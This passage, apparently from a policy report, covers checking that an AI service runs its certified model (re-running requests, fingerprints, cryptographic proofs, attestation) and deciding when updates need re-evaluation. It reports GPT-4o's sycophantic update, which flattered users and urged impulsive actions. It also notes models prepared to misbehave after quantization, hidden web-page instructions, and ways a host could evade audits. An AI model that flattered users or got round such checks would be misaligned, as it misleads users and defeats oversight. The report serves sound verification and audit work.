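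The order matters because a host that knew in advance which requests would be selected could use the certified model only for those. The host could also leave substituted replies out of the log. To catch this, the auditor should send its own requests from ordinary accounts and check that they appear in the log.

If a host uses a different model for 1% of its replies, and re-running a request reliably exposes the substitution, then re-running a random sample of about 300 requests has a 95% chance of catching at least one substituted reply. A host with a million requests a day would need to re-run only 0.03% of them.

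However, a re-run rarely matches the original exactly, even with the same weights. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. A server's order of addition depends on its chips, its software and how many requests it is processing together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the replies then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different replies, even with random word choice switched off.

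Software that always adds in the same order can remove these differences on fixed hardware, but hosts use many kinds. Karvonen and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance for them. In their main method, Token-DiFR, the auditor feeds the whole recorded reply into a trusted copy of the model and checks which token that copy would have chosen at each position, given the host's earlier tokens, so an early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

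Most serving software chooses a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the auditor has the seed, it can reproduce the noise exactly. Suppose the host chose token $t^*$ and the trusted copy prefers $\hat t$. With scores $\ell$ from the trusted copy, noise $g$ and temperature $T$, the gap between them is

$$\delta = \big(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\big) - \big(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\big)$$

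For example, at a temperature of 1, the host's scores are 5.00 for "refund" and 4.90 for "return", and the noise adds 0.30 and 0.38. The host picks "refund", by 5.30 to 5.28. On the auditor's hardware, the score for "refund" is 4.97, so with the same noise the auditor gets "return", by 5.28 to 5.27. The gap is only 0.01, which suggests rounding. A different model would tend to produce larger gaps and more of them. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the host if the average exceeds a limit. The auditor sets this limit by running the certified model on trusted machines.

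Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, the largest with 30 billion weights. When the host was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, 8-bit storage of the intermediate results that a model keeps during a conversation. For the largest model, their standard measure could not reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when they allowed for different types of GPU.

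Setting the tolerance means deciding what counts as the same service. One widely used program ran the 30-billion-weight model correctly but produced gaps about as large as those from 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because including it would have hidden the change they wanted to detect. A certificate that relies on re-running should therefore name the permitted hardware and software.

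A host might also design a substitute model to stay within the tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) compares a model's recorded internal values with recomputed ones, and reports that rounding errors in a common 16-bit format leave a gap that attackers can exploit. Karvonen and colleagues remove much of the noise by averaging over many tokens, but the attack they tested was simple. Their results are better evidence that re-running the model catches faults and ordinary cost-cutting than that it catches a host that has studied the test.

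Some methods store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with each reply, so the auditor doesn't need the seed. One of these, *TOPLOC*, uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in its own tests, which included changes in numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues found it less reliable at detecting small changes such as quantization, while their own fingerprint detected a 4-bit copy from two tokens. A fingerprint shows that the certified model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A host could produce the reply some other way and then run the certified model over it, although this would save little computing.

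Customers of a closed service can't use these methods themselves because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, they don't have the weights, the hidden prompt or the seed. An auditor would need a contract that provides all three and protects any customer conversations in the log. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an alternative in which an attested enclave performs the reference run. The auditor never holds the weights, but has to trust the enclave despite the weaknesses that physical access creates. The paper's experiments included replacing Llama 3 70B with the 8B version.

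### Cryptographic proof

With a cryptographic proof, a customer can check an answer without trusting the hardware or seeing the weights. The usual tool is a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which reveals nothing about the secret numbers in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied it to test results:

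1. The developer translates the model into a system of equations and creates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
3. For each answer, it creates a proof that weights with a particular hash produced it.
4. It publishes the answers and proofs together, so that anyone can work out the score. To keep the answers private, it can instead add a further proof of the score alone.
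5. A user who later doubts an answer from the service can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

The provider can give the user an answer at once and the proof later, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove." If users or auditors choose their challenges at random, the provider can't know which answers it will have to prove.

The obstacle was speed. Proving each token of output from a language model with 250,000 weights, tiny by current standards, took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, proving one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions one after another would take 32 days.

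Proving has since become far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 7B. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) estimates that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype the company developed with outside researchers. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and is the largest model in any of these experiments.

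Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. The provider first spends about 39 minutes creating a commitment, a published value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

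FlashProve still needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text, though proving only one request in a thousand would add less than 10% to total GPU time. A bigger obstacle is that the proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched that version's choices at every position. An honest host that serves the ordinary version therefore can't expect to prove its replies if every token must match. It would have to serve the whole-number version, and the evaluator would have to test that version too. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its Claude services.

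*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a whole reply, including random word choice and the point at which the reply stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and cost about 6 cents. The whole-number version of the model chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The proofs don't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models.

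Song proposes leaving the ordinary service unchanged and proving randomly chosen parts of each calculation, with an allowance for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's main full result is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so the method is much further from commercial use than its aim suggests.

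A proof also has to refer to the model that the evaluator tested. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from its public weights, but outsiders can't do that for a closed model. The evaluator of a closed model should request proofs for some of its own test questions and record the commitment that the proofs refer to. If the public service later supplies proofs for the same commitment, the weights are the same.

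| | Attestation | Re-running | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a customer has to trust | The chip maker, the physical security of the servers and the reference values | The auditor or enclave that repeats the work, the log and the tolerance | The cryptography, the checking program and the link between the commitment and the tested model |
| Reported cost | 48 times GPU costs without a GPU in the enclave; an estimated 5 times with one | One extra run for each sampled request | About 40 to 95 times the computing for each request proved |
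| Largest model shown | 8 billion weights in Attestable Audits; 70 billion in IMMACULATE's reference runs | 70 billion weights | 400 billion weights, for up to 1,024 tokens |

For most commercial services, attesting every session and re-running a small sample is currently the most practical combination. The re-runs could expose a host that forged its attestations while running a cheaper model, because the forgery wouldn't make that model's tokens match the certified model's. Proofs are better suited to disputes over individual answers, where the computation they require matters less.

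### Who approves the reference values

Each of these methods compares a service with a record of what should be running. A host that can change the record can serve a different model and still pass the check, so customers need to know who controls the record.

Cohere approves the reference values for its own service. For AMD machines, it signs each release of approved values and enters it in Rekor, a public log. Customers can therefore see what Cohere approved, but the guide doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved configurations for its own system, and would prefer a regulator, standards body or consortium to hold it. A commercial host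 has an even stronger reason to approve whatever is cheapest to run.

No single organisation is well placed to approve every part. The chip maker knows which firmware is safe, a security firm can review the serving software, and the evaluator knows which weights, prompt, filters and settings it tested. Each could sign its own part, and the customer's software could refuse to connect without all the signatures. The evaluator of Tern Support 2 already signs the manifest, so that signature could also cover the expected measurement.

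Approval also has to be quick. A security patch changes the measurement, so if approval takes two weeks, the host must either keep running software with a known weakness or fail its customers' checks. After a short test, an approver could accept an urgent patch for 14 days and state publicly that the full review is pending.

### Who keeps the log, and who may revoke

The reference values should be kept in a public log that nobody can change unnoticed. In the design Bicakci recommends, the hashes of the entries build on one another, so anyone who saved an earlier state of the log can detect a deletion or change. The agency enters its approved configuration when it adopts the policy, so it can't redefine the correct version after a dispute begins.

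The log's keeper could still refuse an entry or show different versions to different people, so the host shouldn't be the only keeper. Several independent organisations should hold copies and compare them. The log can contain hashes instead of secret prompts or weights. Someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, but adding a long random value to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

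Approvals also need to end when someone finds a fault, and who should withdraw them depends on the fault. A chip maker can revoke a leaked signing key, and a developer can withdraw a faulty software version. An evaluator that finds a mistake in its test should be able to withdraw its approval without the host's consent, since the host loses business when its service stops. A regulator may need the same power if the evaluator refuses to act. The chip maker can revoke a leaked key only after someone discovers the leak, and a host that extracted a key from its own machine is unlikely to report it.

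Revocation protects customers only if their software checks for it and acts on it. Cohere uses short-lived Intel tokens, so a session can't rely on an old check for long. However, Cohere treats outdated Intel firmware as a warning, not a failure, and advises customers to review the security notices. This avoids shutting down a hospital's service over a minor flaw, but it also lets a service keep running with a serious flaw if nobody reads the warning. A certificate should specify beforehand which flaws end it immediately and which allow time for repairs.

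### Prompts and classifiers outside the measured part

Suppose Tern's host measures the weights and serving software, but the software fetches the system prompt from an ordinary database. If an employee changes the prompt to discourage refunds, attestation still succeeds because no measured part has changed. It also succeeds if a safety classifier on another server stops running, or if a program outside the enclave edits the answers before customers see them.

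Camargo proposes that the signed statement cover the rules that shape a model's output as well as its weights. With hashes of the weights $\theta$, the output rules $I$, the settings for choosing words $S$ and the serving code $C$, and a time $t$, it would be

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\theta), H(I), H(S), H(C), t\big)$$

A log designed to reveal tampering would record every change to the rules, and independent reviewers would judge whether the rules match what the provider has declared. Reviewers are needed because a hash can show that an instruction to favour one company's products was active, but not whether the instruction was acceptable. Bicakci similarly includes the prompt template and scoring rules in the measurement.

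If the entire prompt were fixed, the shop's holiday notices would break the attestation. The enclave could instead hold the approved template and a small program that accepts changes only in the marked fields. The enclave would sign each answer together with a hash of the completed prompt, so an auditor could later check exactly what the model received.

A classifier on a separate server needs its own attestation. The main enclave should also withhold an answer until the classifier's enclave has signed its approval. Otherwise, the host could attest to a working filter and route the answers around it. Cryptographic proofs have a similar gap. Song's commitment covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words, but classifiers and summaries from other models need their own commitments.

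Even a complete measurement protects only the customers who check it. A host could route business clients that run checking software to attested machines and everyone else to a cheaper model. Apps should therefore run the check automatically, and a certificate should state whether it covers all of a provider's traffic or only the attested part.

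## Deciding which updates need a new evaluation

When attestation or outside tests show that a service has changed since its evaluation, someone has to decide whether the old results still apply. Requiring a full evaluation for every change keeps the evidence current but delays improvements. If a provider makes one change a week and an evaluation takes four weeks, the provider must either run four evaluations at once or combine its changes into a monthly release. Even a filter that would stop a known jailbreak has to wait for evaluation.

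A provider can make dozens of exempt changes that each look harmless and end up with a service that nobody has tested as a whole. It is also hard to tell in advance which changes will have a small effect, because a minor edit sometimes changes behaviour a lot.

### A routine update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT since the previous May. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

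OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each, it typically tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April model did well on the usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease.

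The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time can't rule out such combined effects. Five changes, for example, can combine in $2^5 = 32$ ways, including none and all of them, and testing each change separately covers only five.

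By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rule requiring a full evaluation of every prompt edit would have delayed Sunday's edit, the quicker of the two remedies. Restoring an earlier version raises fewer doubts, because its test results apply again if the prompt, filters and other settings also go back to what they were.

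A duty to re-evaluate would not have prevented the release, because OpenAI did evaluate the update but lacked a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a launch even when other measurements look good. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

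### How EU and US texts define a significant change

Under the EU AI Act, a conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The same definition helps to decide when a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25.

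The amount of code or training data involved doesn't matter under this definition. A one-word edit could be substantial if it made a recruitment tool discriminate, while extensive retraining might not be if the provider had planned it. Deciding when a change "affects" compliance is difficult. Providers of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so a drop below the stated figure would be a strong sign that compliance is affected. A drop that leaves accuracy above that figure is harder to classify.

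Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that retrains its system by hand every three months does not clearly fall within that exemption. It can still rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition, but it would need to show that the original assessment covered this kind of retraining, not merely that it had always expected to retrain.

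For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice applies a different test. A developer that signs the code gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can have that effect. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example if the model hasn't changed.

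The code's test covers cases that any list of technical changes would miss, because a conclusion can become wrong while the model stays the same. If researchers publish a jailbreak that defeats every filter the developer relies on, the developer's explanation no longer holds. A serious incident can also show that the original tests missed something. But the word "materially" leaves much room for judgement, and the developer makes the first decision about its own model.

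The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples are releasing any of the model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and adding a new feature. A transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys the modified model.

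This definition is partly circular, because a developer has to assess the risk of a modification if it is substantial, and a substantial modification is one that requires a risk assessment. The bill leaves the criteria to regulations, due within 180 days of enactment. Large developers would also have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

The emphasis on deployment makes it unclear whether retraining counts as a substantial modification. If a developer retrains a model but offers it through the same interface with the same features, its deployment has arguably not changed. Elsewhere, the bill counts the computing power used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that retraining can qualify. The same reporting duty applies to a "new" model, and because the bill doesn't define "new",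 a heavily retrained model might need a report on that ground. The regulations could settle whether retraining counts, but an update like GPT-4o's would probably still fall outside the bill's definition because sycophancy is not among the catastrophic risks it covers.

Abraham and Bucknall criticise existing frameworks for using words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to measured changes in behaviour. Two competent companies could make the same update and reach opposite conclusions about their duties.

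### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get some updates authorised before they sell a device. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

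FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states whether software or staff will make the change, how often, and whether every device will get the same version.
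- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and tell users. It fixes the pass marks beforehand.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and their cumulative effect.

The manufacturer should link every change to the method for testing it. If the updated device fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the update out. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the version of the guidance reissued in August, recommends the same three parts, though only the underlying law is binding.

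A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, compatibility with new equipment, or better performance for a particular group within the original patient population. It can't change the device's intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to "improve the model" would be too vague.

The agency's invented examples show where the limits lie:

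| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim that the retrained model can now predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis for primary care providers | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
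| Recommended ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, tested by the agreed method | The same retraining, if the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard |

In the alarm example, retraining gave the model a useful new ability, making predictions, but nobody had agreed on how to test them, so the manufacturer can't advertise them under the plan. In the ventilator example, the kind of change is acceptable but the testing is not. Authorisation therefore depends on both making only the listed changes and following the procedure. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order, and it generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan.

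Few manufacturers use the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that later research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers don't use plans, which the researchers called a "missed opportunity". A manufacturer may not know what it will want to change in two years, or may expect to replace the product before a plan becomes useful.

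These counts don't show whether updates made under a plan are safe. Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, provides some evidence of how a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original device. The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to confirm that results for subgroups of patients fell below the previous version's by no more than an agreed margin. The original targets remain the minimum for later updates, but one product can't show how well plans protect patients in general.

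A plan suits a device with one purpose and an accepted measure of success. For example, a manufacturer can say in advance how many misplaced feeding tubes its software should detect. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to set pass marks for everything its users do, and OpenAI's experience shows that the developer may omit the quality that later fails. A deployer with a narrow product could write a plan more easily. The permitted ranges in Tern Support 2's manifest are a simple version of one, although most of them lack the tests that the FDA would expect.

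### Three triggers based on behaviour and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the general legal terms with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move beyond a threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a dangerous ability appears | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
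| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing, tools, the computing budget or the tokenizer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed time |

Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter most. A provider can apply the component trigger by reading its own change records, but the other two require tests after every change. The provider saves work by running a quick automated screen each time and the full evaluation only when a change fails the screen.

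The component trigger would make many silent updates public, because the provider must disclose a new classifier whether or not it expects users to notice. But the trigger's list of components doesn't include the weights. A provider could therefore fine-tune or quantize a model without triggering any duty, as long as the measured behaviour stayed within the thresholds. Adding the weights and their number format to the list would cover these changes with little extra work.

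GPT-4o's update is a useful test of the proposal. It looked good on the usual benchmarks, so the capability trigger might not have fired. A large enough set of everyday conversations would probably have shown a change in tone and set off the drift trigger. But that trigger requires only new documentation, so OpenAI could have documented the shift and released the model anyway. Someone should read a sample of the changed answers whenever behaviour drifts, and order a full evaluation if the change looks harmful.

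Providers may also learn to pass tests that use the fixed prompts while the model's behaviour changes on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, which would reduce the problem without removing it.

### Testing whether an update is worse

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses a statistical test to decide whether an update needs a new evaluation. The current model and its proposed replacement process the same requests. When they make the same decision, the replacement can't be worse on that request, whatever the right decision was, so any difference in quality must come from requests on which they disagree.

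Let $\rho$ be the share of requests on which the models disagree and $\Delta$ the rise in the error rate after the update. If each error counts as 1, then

$$|\Delta| \le \rho$$

Suppose the recruitment firm tries an update to its tool, which either shortlists an applicant or does not. If the old and new versions disagree on 200 of 50,000 applications, the error rate across the 50,000 can't have risen by more than 0.4 percentage points. After allowing for chance, the firm can conclude that any rise is below a tolerance of 1 point, without checking whether any decision was right. Balachandran calls this the zero-label tier.

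If the versions disagree on 3,000 applications, the error rate could have changed by as much as 6 points in either direction. Reviewers then judge a random sample of the disagreements. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the versions disagree on application $t$ and 0 otherwise, let $q_t$ be the chance that reviewers judge a disagreement, and let $L_t$ be 1 if they do. With $D_t$ as the new version's error minus the old one's, the estimate is

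$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} A_t\,\frac{L_t}{q_t}\,D_t$$

Dividing by $q_t$ makes each judged case also count for the similar cases that reviewers skipped. If reviewers judge one in five disagreements, they might find the new version wrong in 320 of 600 cases and right in 280. Those 40 extra errors scale up to an estimated 200 across all 50,000 applications, which raises the error rate by 0.4 percentage points.

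The firm recalculates a confidence interval around the estimate as results arrive. It approves the update if the whole interval lies below the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and raises an alarm if the whole interval lies above zero. The interval stays valid however often the firm checks it, so the firm can stop as soon as it reaches either result. If an update raises the error rate by half a point, the firm could either approve it or raise an alarm, because the increase is above zero but below the 1-point tolerance.

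The reviewers must choose cases before anyone knows which version was right. If they judged only applications that led to complaints, the sample would be biased and the guarantee would fail.

Balachandran ran more than 14,000 simulated audits on 785 pairs of models. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the harmless updates that qualified for approval passed without any human judgements. Harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when reviewers sampled all requests. In the main experiments, the test detected 651 of the 660 updates that had raised the error rate by at least 2 points and raised no false alarms.

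The experiments also show that the type of change is a poor guide to its effect. Storing the weights of a small classifier in 8 or even 4 bits made almost no difference. Compressing the weights another way, by halving the rank of the weight matrix, raised the error rate by a median of 14 points.

These results come from classification tasks, and the largest language model tested had 1.4 billion weights. The method only works for decisions that either match or differ. Two versions of a chatbot rarely write exactly the same paragraph, so they would appear to disagree on nearly everything, and reviewers would have to judge the quality of each answer. Balachandran's guarantees don't cover such open-ended answers, so the test could not have certified the GPT-4o update. It suits narrower questions, such as whether Tern grants a refund.

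Traffic also changes. When the mix of requests shifted in sudden bursts, the standard interval missed the running average of the change in 15.9% of runs, though it was designed to miss in at most 5%. Restarting the interval every 2,000 requests lowered the miss rate for each window to 6.5%.

### One error budget for many updates

As with repeated outside tests, the chances of a false verdict accumulate. If a firm tests ten updates separately, with a 5% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one error could be as high as

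$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

if the tests are independent. Balachandran therefore sets one budget for the whole series. For a total budget $\delta$, a schedule that never runs out gives update $k$ the share

$$\delta_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{k^2}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta_k = \delta$$

If the total allowed chance of a false verdict is 5%, the first update gets about 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The chance of any false verdict stays at or below 5% over an unlimited number of updates. Later tests need stronger evidence, but the number of judgements grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta_k$, so the tenth test needs a little more than twice as many as a similar first test.

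### How ten tolerable losses add up

The error budget limits false approvals but not the total harm from correct ones. A correctly approved update can still be worse than the version just before it, by less than the tolerance, and it then becomes the standard for the next comparison, so small losses can add up over many updates.

Suppose Tern answers 95% of its test questions correctly and its owner accepts any update that loses less than 1 point. Let $a_k$ be the accuracy after update $k$. The total loss after ten updates is

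$$a_0 - a_{10} = (a_0-a_1) + (a_1-a_2) + \dots + (a_9-a_{10}) < 10 \text{ points}$$

In the worst case, each of the ten updates loses almost a full point, and accuracy falls from 95% to just over 85%. The service is then far below the standard in its certificate, even though all ten approvals were correct. If each update were equally likely to gain or lose a point, the typical change after ten would be about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3$ points in either direction. But updates that save money may all change quality in the same direction.

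The owner could reduce the tolerance for each update to 0.1 points, so that ten updates could lose no more than 1 point in total. But when the models disagree on a share of requests $\rho$ well above the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number of judgements needed grows with $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many.

A better approach is to compare each update with both the previous version and the certified one. This catches the gradual decline once the total loss exceeds the tolerance. The comparison still takes more work over time, because ten updates that each change 2% of decisions could leave the latest version disagreeing with the original on up to 20%. The host also has to keep the certified version available, or at least its answers to a large set of questions.

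Each update still needs to be compared with its predecessor. If earlier updates raised Tern's accuracy from 95% to 98%, an update that lowered it back to 95% would match the original but be 3 points less accurate than the version customers were using. The FDA recommends both comparisons for devices with a change plan.

US device law has a similar safeguard for new products. Of the 1,614 authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026, 1,553 went through a process called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its own device with the version that existed before those changes. But once the FDA clears the changed version in a later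 application, manufacturers can compare new devices with that version, and small differences can begin to accumulate again.

### Five updates under six rules

Suppose Heron 3's developer also sells a tool that uses the model to shortlist job applicants. Suppose too that the EU's high-risk duties are in force, that the FRONTIER Act has passed in its July form and that the developer has a change plan like those for medical devices. The plan and the EU documentation both provide for 8-bit weights and for retraining on new hiring records, with a pass mark for each. The table shows how six rules apply to five updates of the tool.

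| Rule | Typo in the prompt | New safety classifier | 8-bit weights | Web access | New fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | No new assessment if compliance is unaffected | New assessment if compliance is affected | No new assessment within the plan | New assessment likely | No new assessment within the plan |
| EU Model Report | No update | Update if the change materially weakens the case for safety | Update only after a material change in abilities or behaviour | Update likely before release | Update before release if abilities or behaviour change materially |
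| FRONTIER Act | No report | Unclear | Probably no report | Report if the new feature needs a catastrophic-risk assessment | Unclear; a report if the result is a "new" model |
| Device-style change plan | Record the edit | New application if safety could change significantly | Release after passing the agreed tests | New application | Release after passing the agreed tests |
| Three triggers | Disclose | Disclose; re-evaluate if refusals change significantly | No duty unless tests show a shift | Disclose; re-evaluate if a dangerous ability appears | Depends on the measured shift |
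| No-regression test | Probably passes without human judgements | Judge a sample of changed decisions | Probably passes without human judgements | Judge a sample of changed decisions | Judge a sample of changed decisions |

Correcting the typo seems the easiest case. Only the component trigger would make the change public, and most corrections need no further attention. But changing one letter can reverse an instruction, for example if the prompt told the tool to "now" reject applicants with career gaps and the developer corrected the word to "not". The developer can catch such cases by running the automated screen on every prompt edit.

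The rules treat the classifier differently because they protect against different harms. A new filter might block hacking requests better but refuse more legitimate questions about disability. A worse experience for disabled applicants would not matter under the FRONTIER Act, which covers only catastrophic risk, but could matter a great deal under the EU's high-risk requirements. The no-regression test would detect the effect only if the firm counted a wrongly blocked application as an error.

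For 8-bit weights, most of the rules rely on finding no change in ordinary behaviour. This is reasonable when a model from a trusted source is converted carefully. It protects less well against a model that someone has prepared to misbehave after quantization, because the bad behaviour may appear only in response to rare requests. The tests in the plan should therefore include safety prompts as well as typical applications.

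Web access rightly gets the most attention under the legal texts. The tool could now find an applicant's religion or health history online, or follow hidden instructions on a web page. This change could still pass a no-regression test of average accuracy, since a few manipulated applications would hardly affect the average. The update needs new tests designed for these risks, not just a repeat of the old ones.

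The fine-tune produces the widest disagreement. It changes every answer the model might give, yet under the EU definition and the device-style plan it could go ahead without outside approval. Skipping that approval is defensible if the agreed tests are demanding and the new hiring records resemble the old ones. If the firm has started recruiting in another country, the records no longer fit the plan's assumptions, and the developer should treat the update as unplanned.

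The six rules don't clearly allow the developer to release an urgent fix before testing it. In an emergency, the certificate could let the developer restore the last certified version or tighten a filter to block a newly discovered attack. The developer would report either measure within a day. If it tightened a filter, it would also run the automated screen at once, and the evaluator would have ten business days to test the safeguards. If the evaluator had not approved the new filter by then, the part of the certificate that covers safeguards would lapse, but the results for shortlisting accuracy could stand if the screen showed no change in them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend reviews after major changes and serious incidents.

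## Inspecting systems in use and acting on a mismatch

Even if a certificate lists every component and specifies which updates invalidate it, someone still has to check what the servers are running a month later. Gambling regulators have done similar checks on slot machines for decades. Software determines how often a slot machine pays out, the casino earns more if it pays out less, and players can't tell from a few games whether anyone has altered the software.

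### How regulators check gambling machines

In Nevada, approval and inspection take four steps. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) sets out the first three:

1. The manufacturer submits the machine to an independent laboratory that the Board has registered. The laboratory tests it and confirms that the source code it reviewed produces materially the same software as the production version.
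2. The laboratory reports the SHA-1 hash of each relevant file as it will appear after installation, along with the version numbers and the configuration tested. It signs under penalty of perjury that, to the best of its knowledge, the product meets the state's rules.
3. The Board's chair approves or rejects the machine, or refers the decision to the full Board and the state's Gaming Commission. The chair can first require a trial of up to 180 days in a casino.
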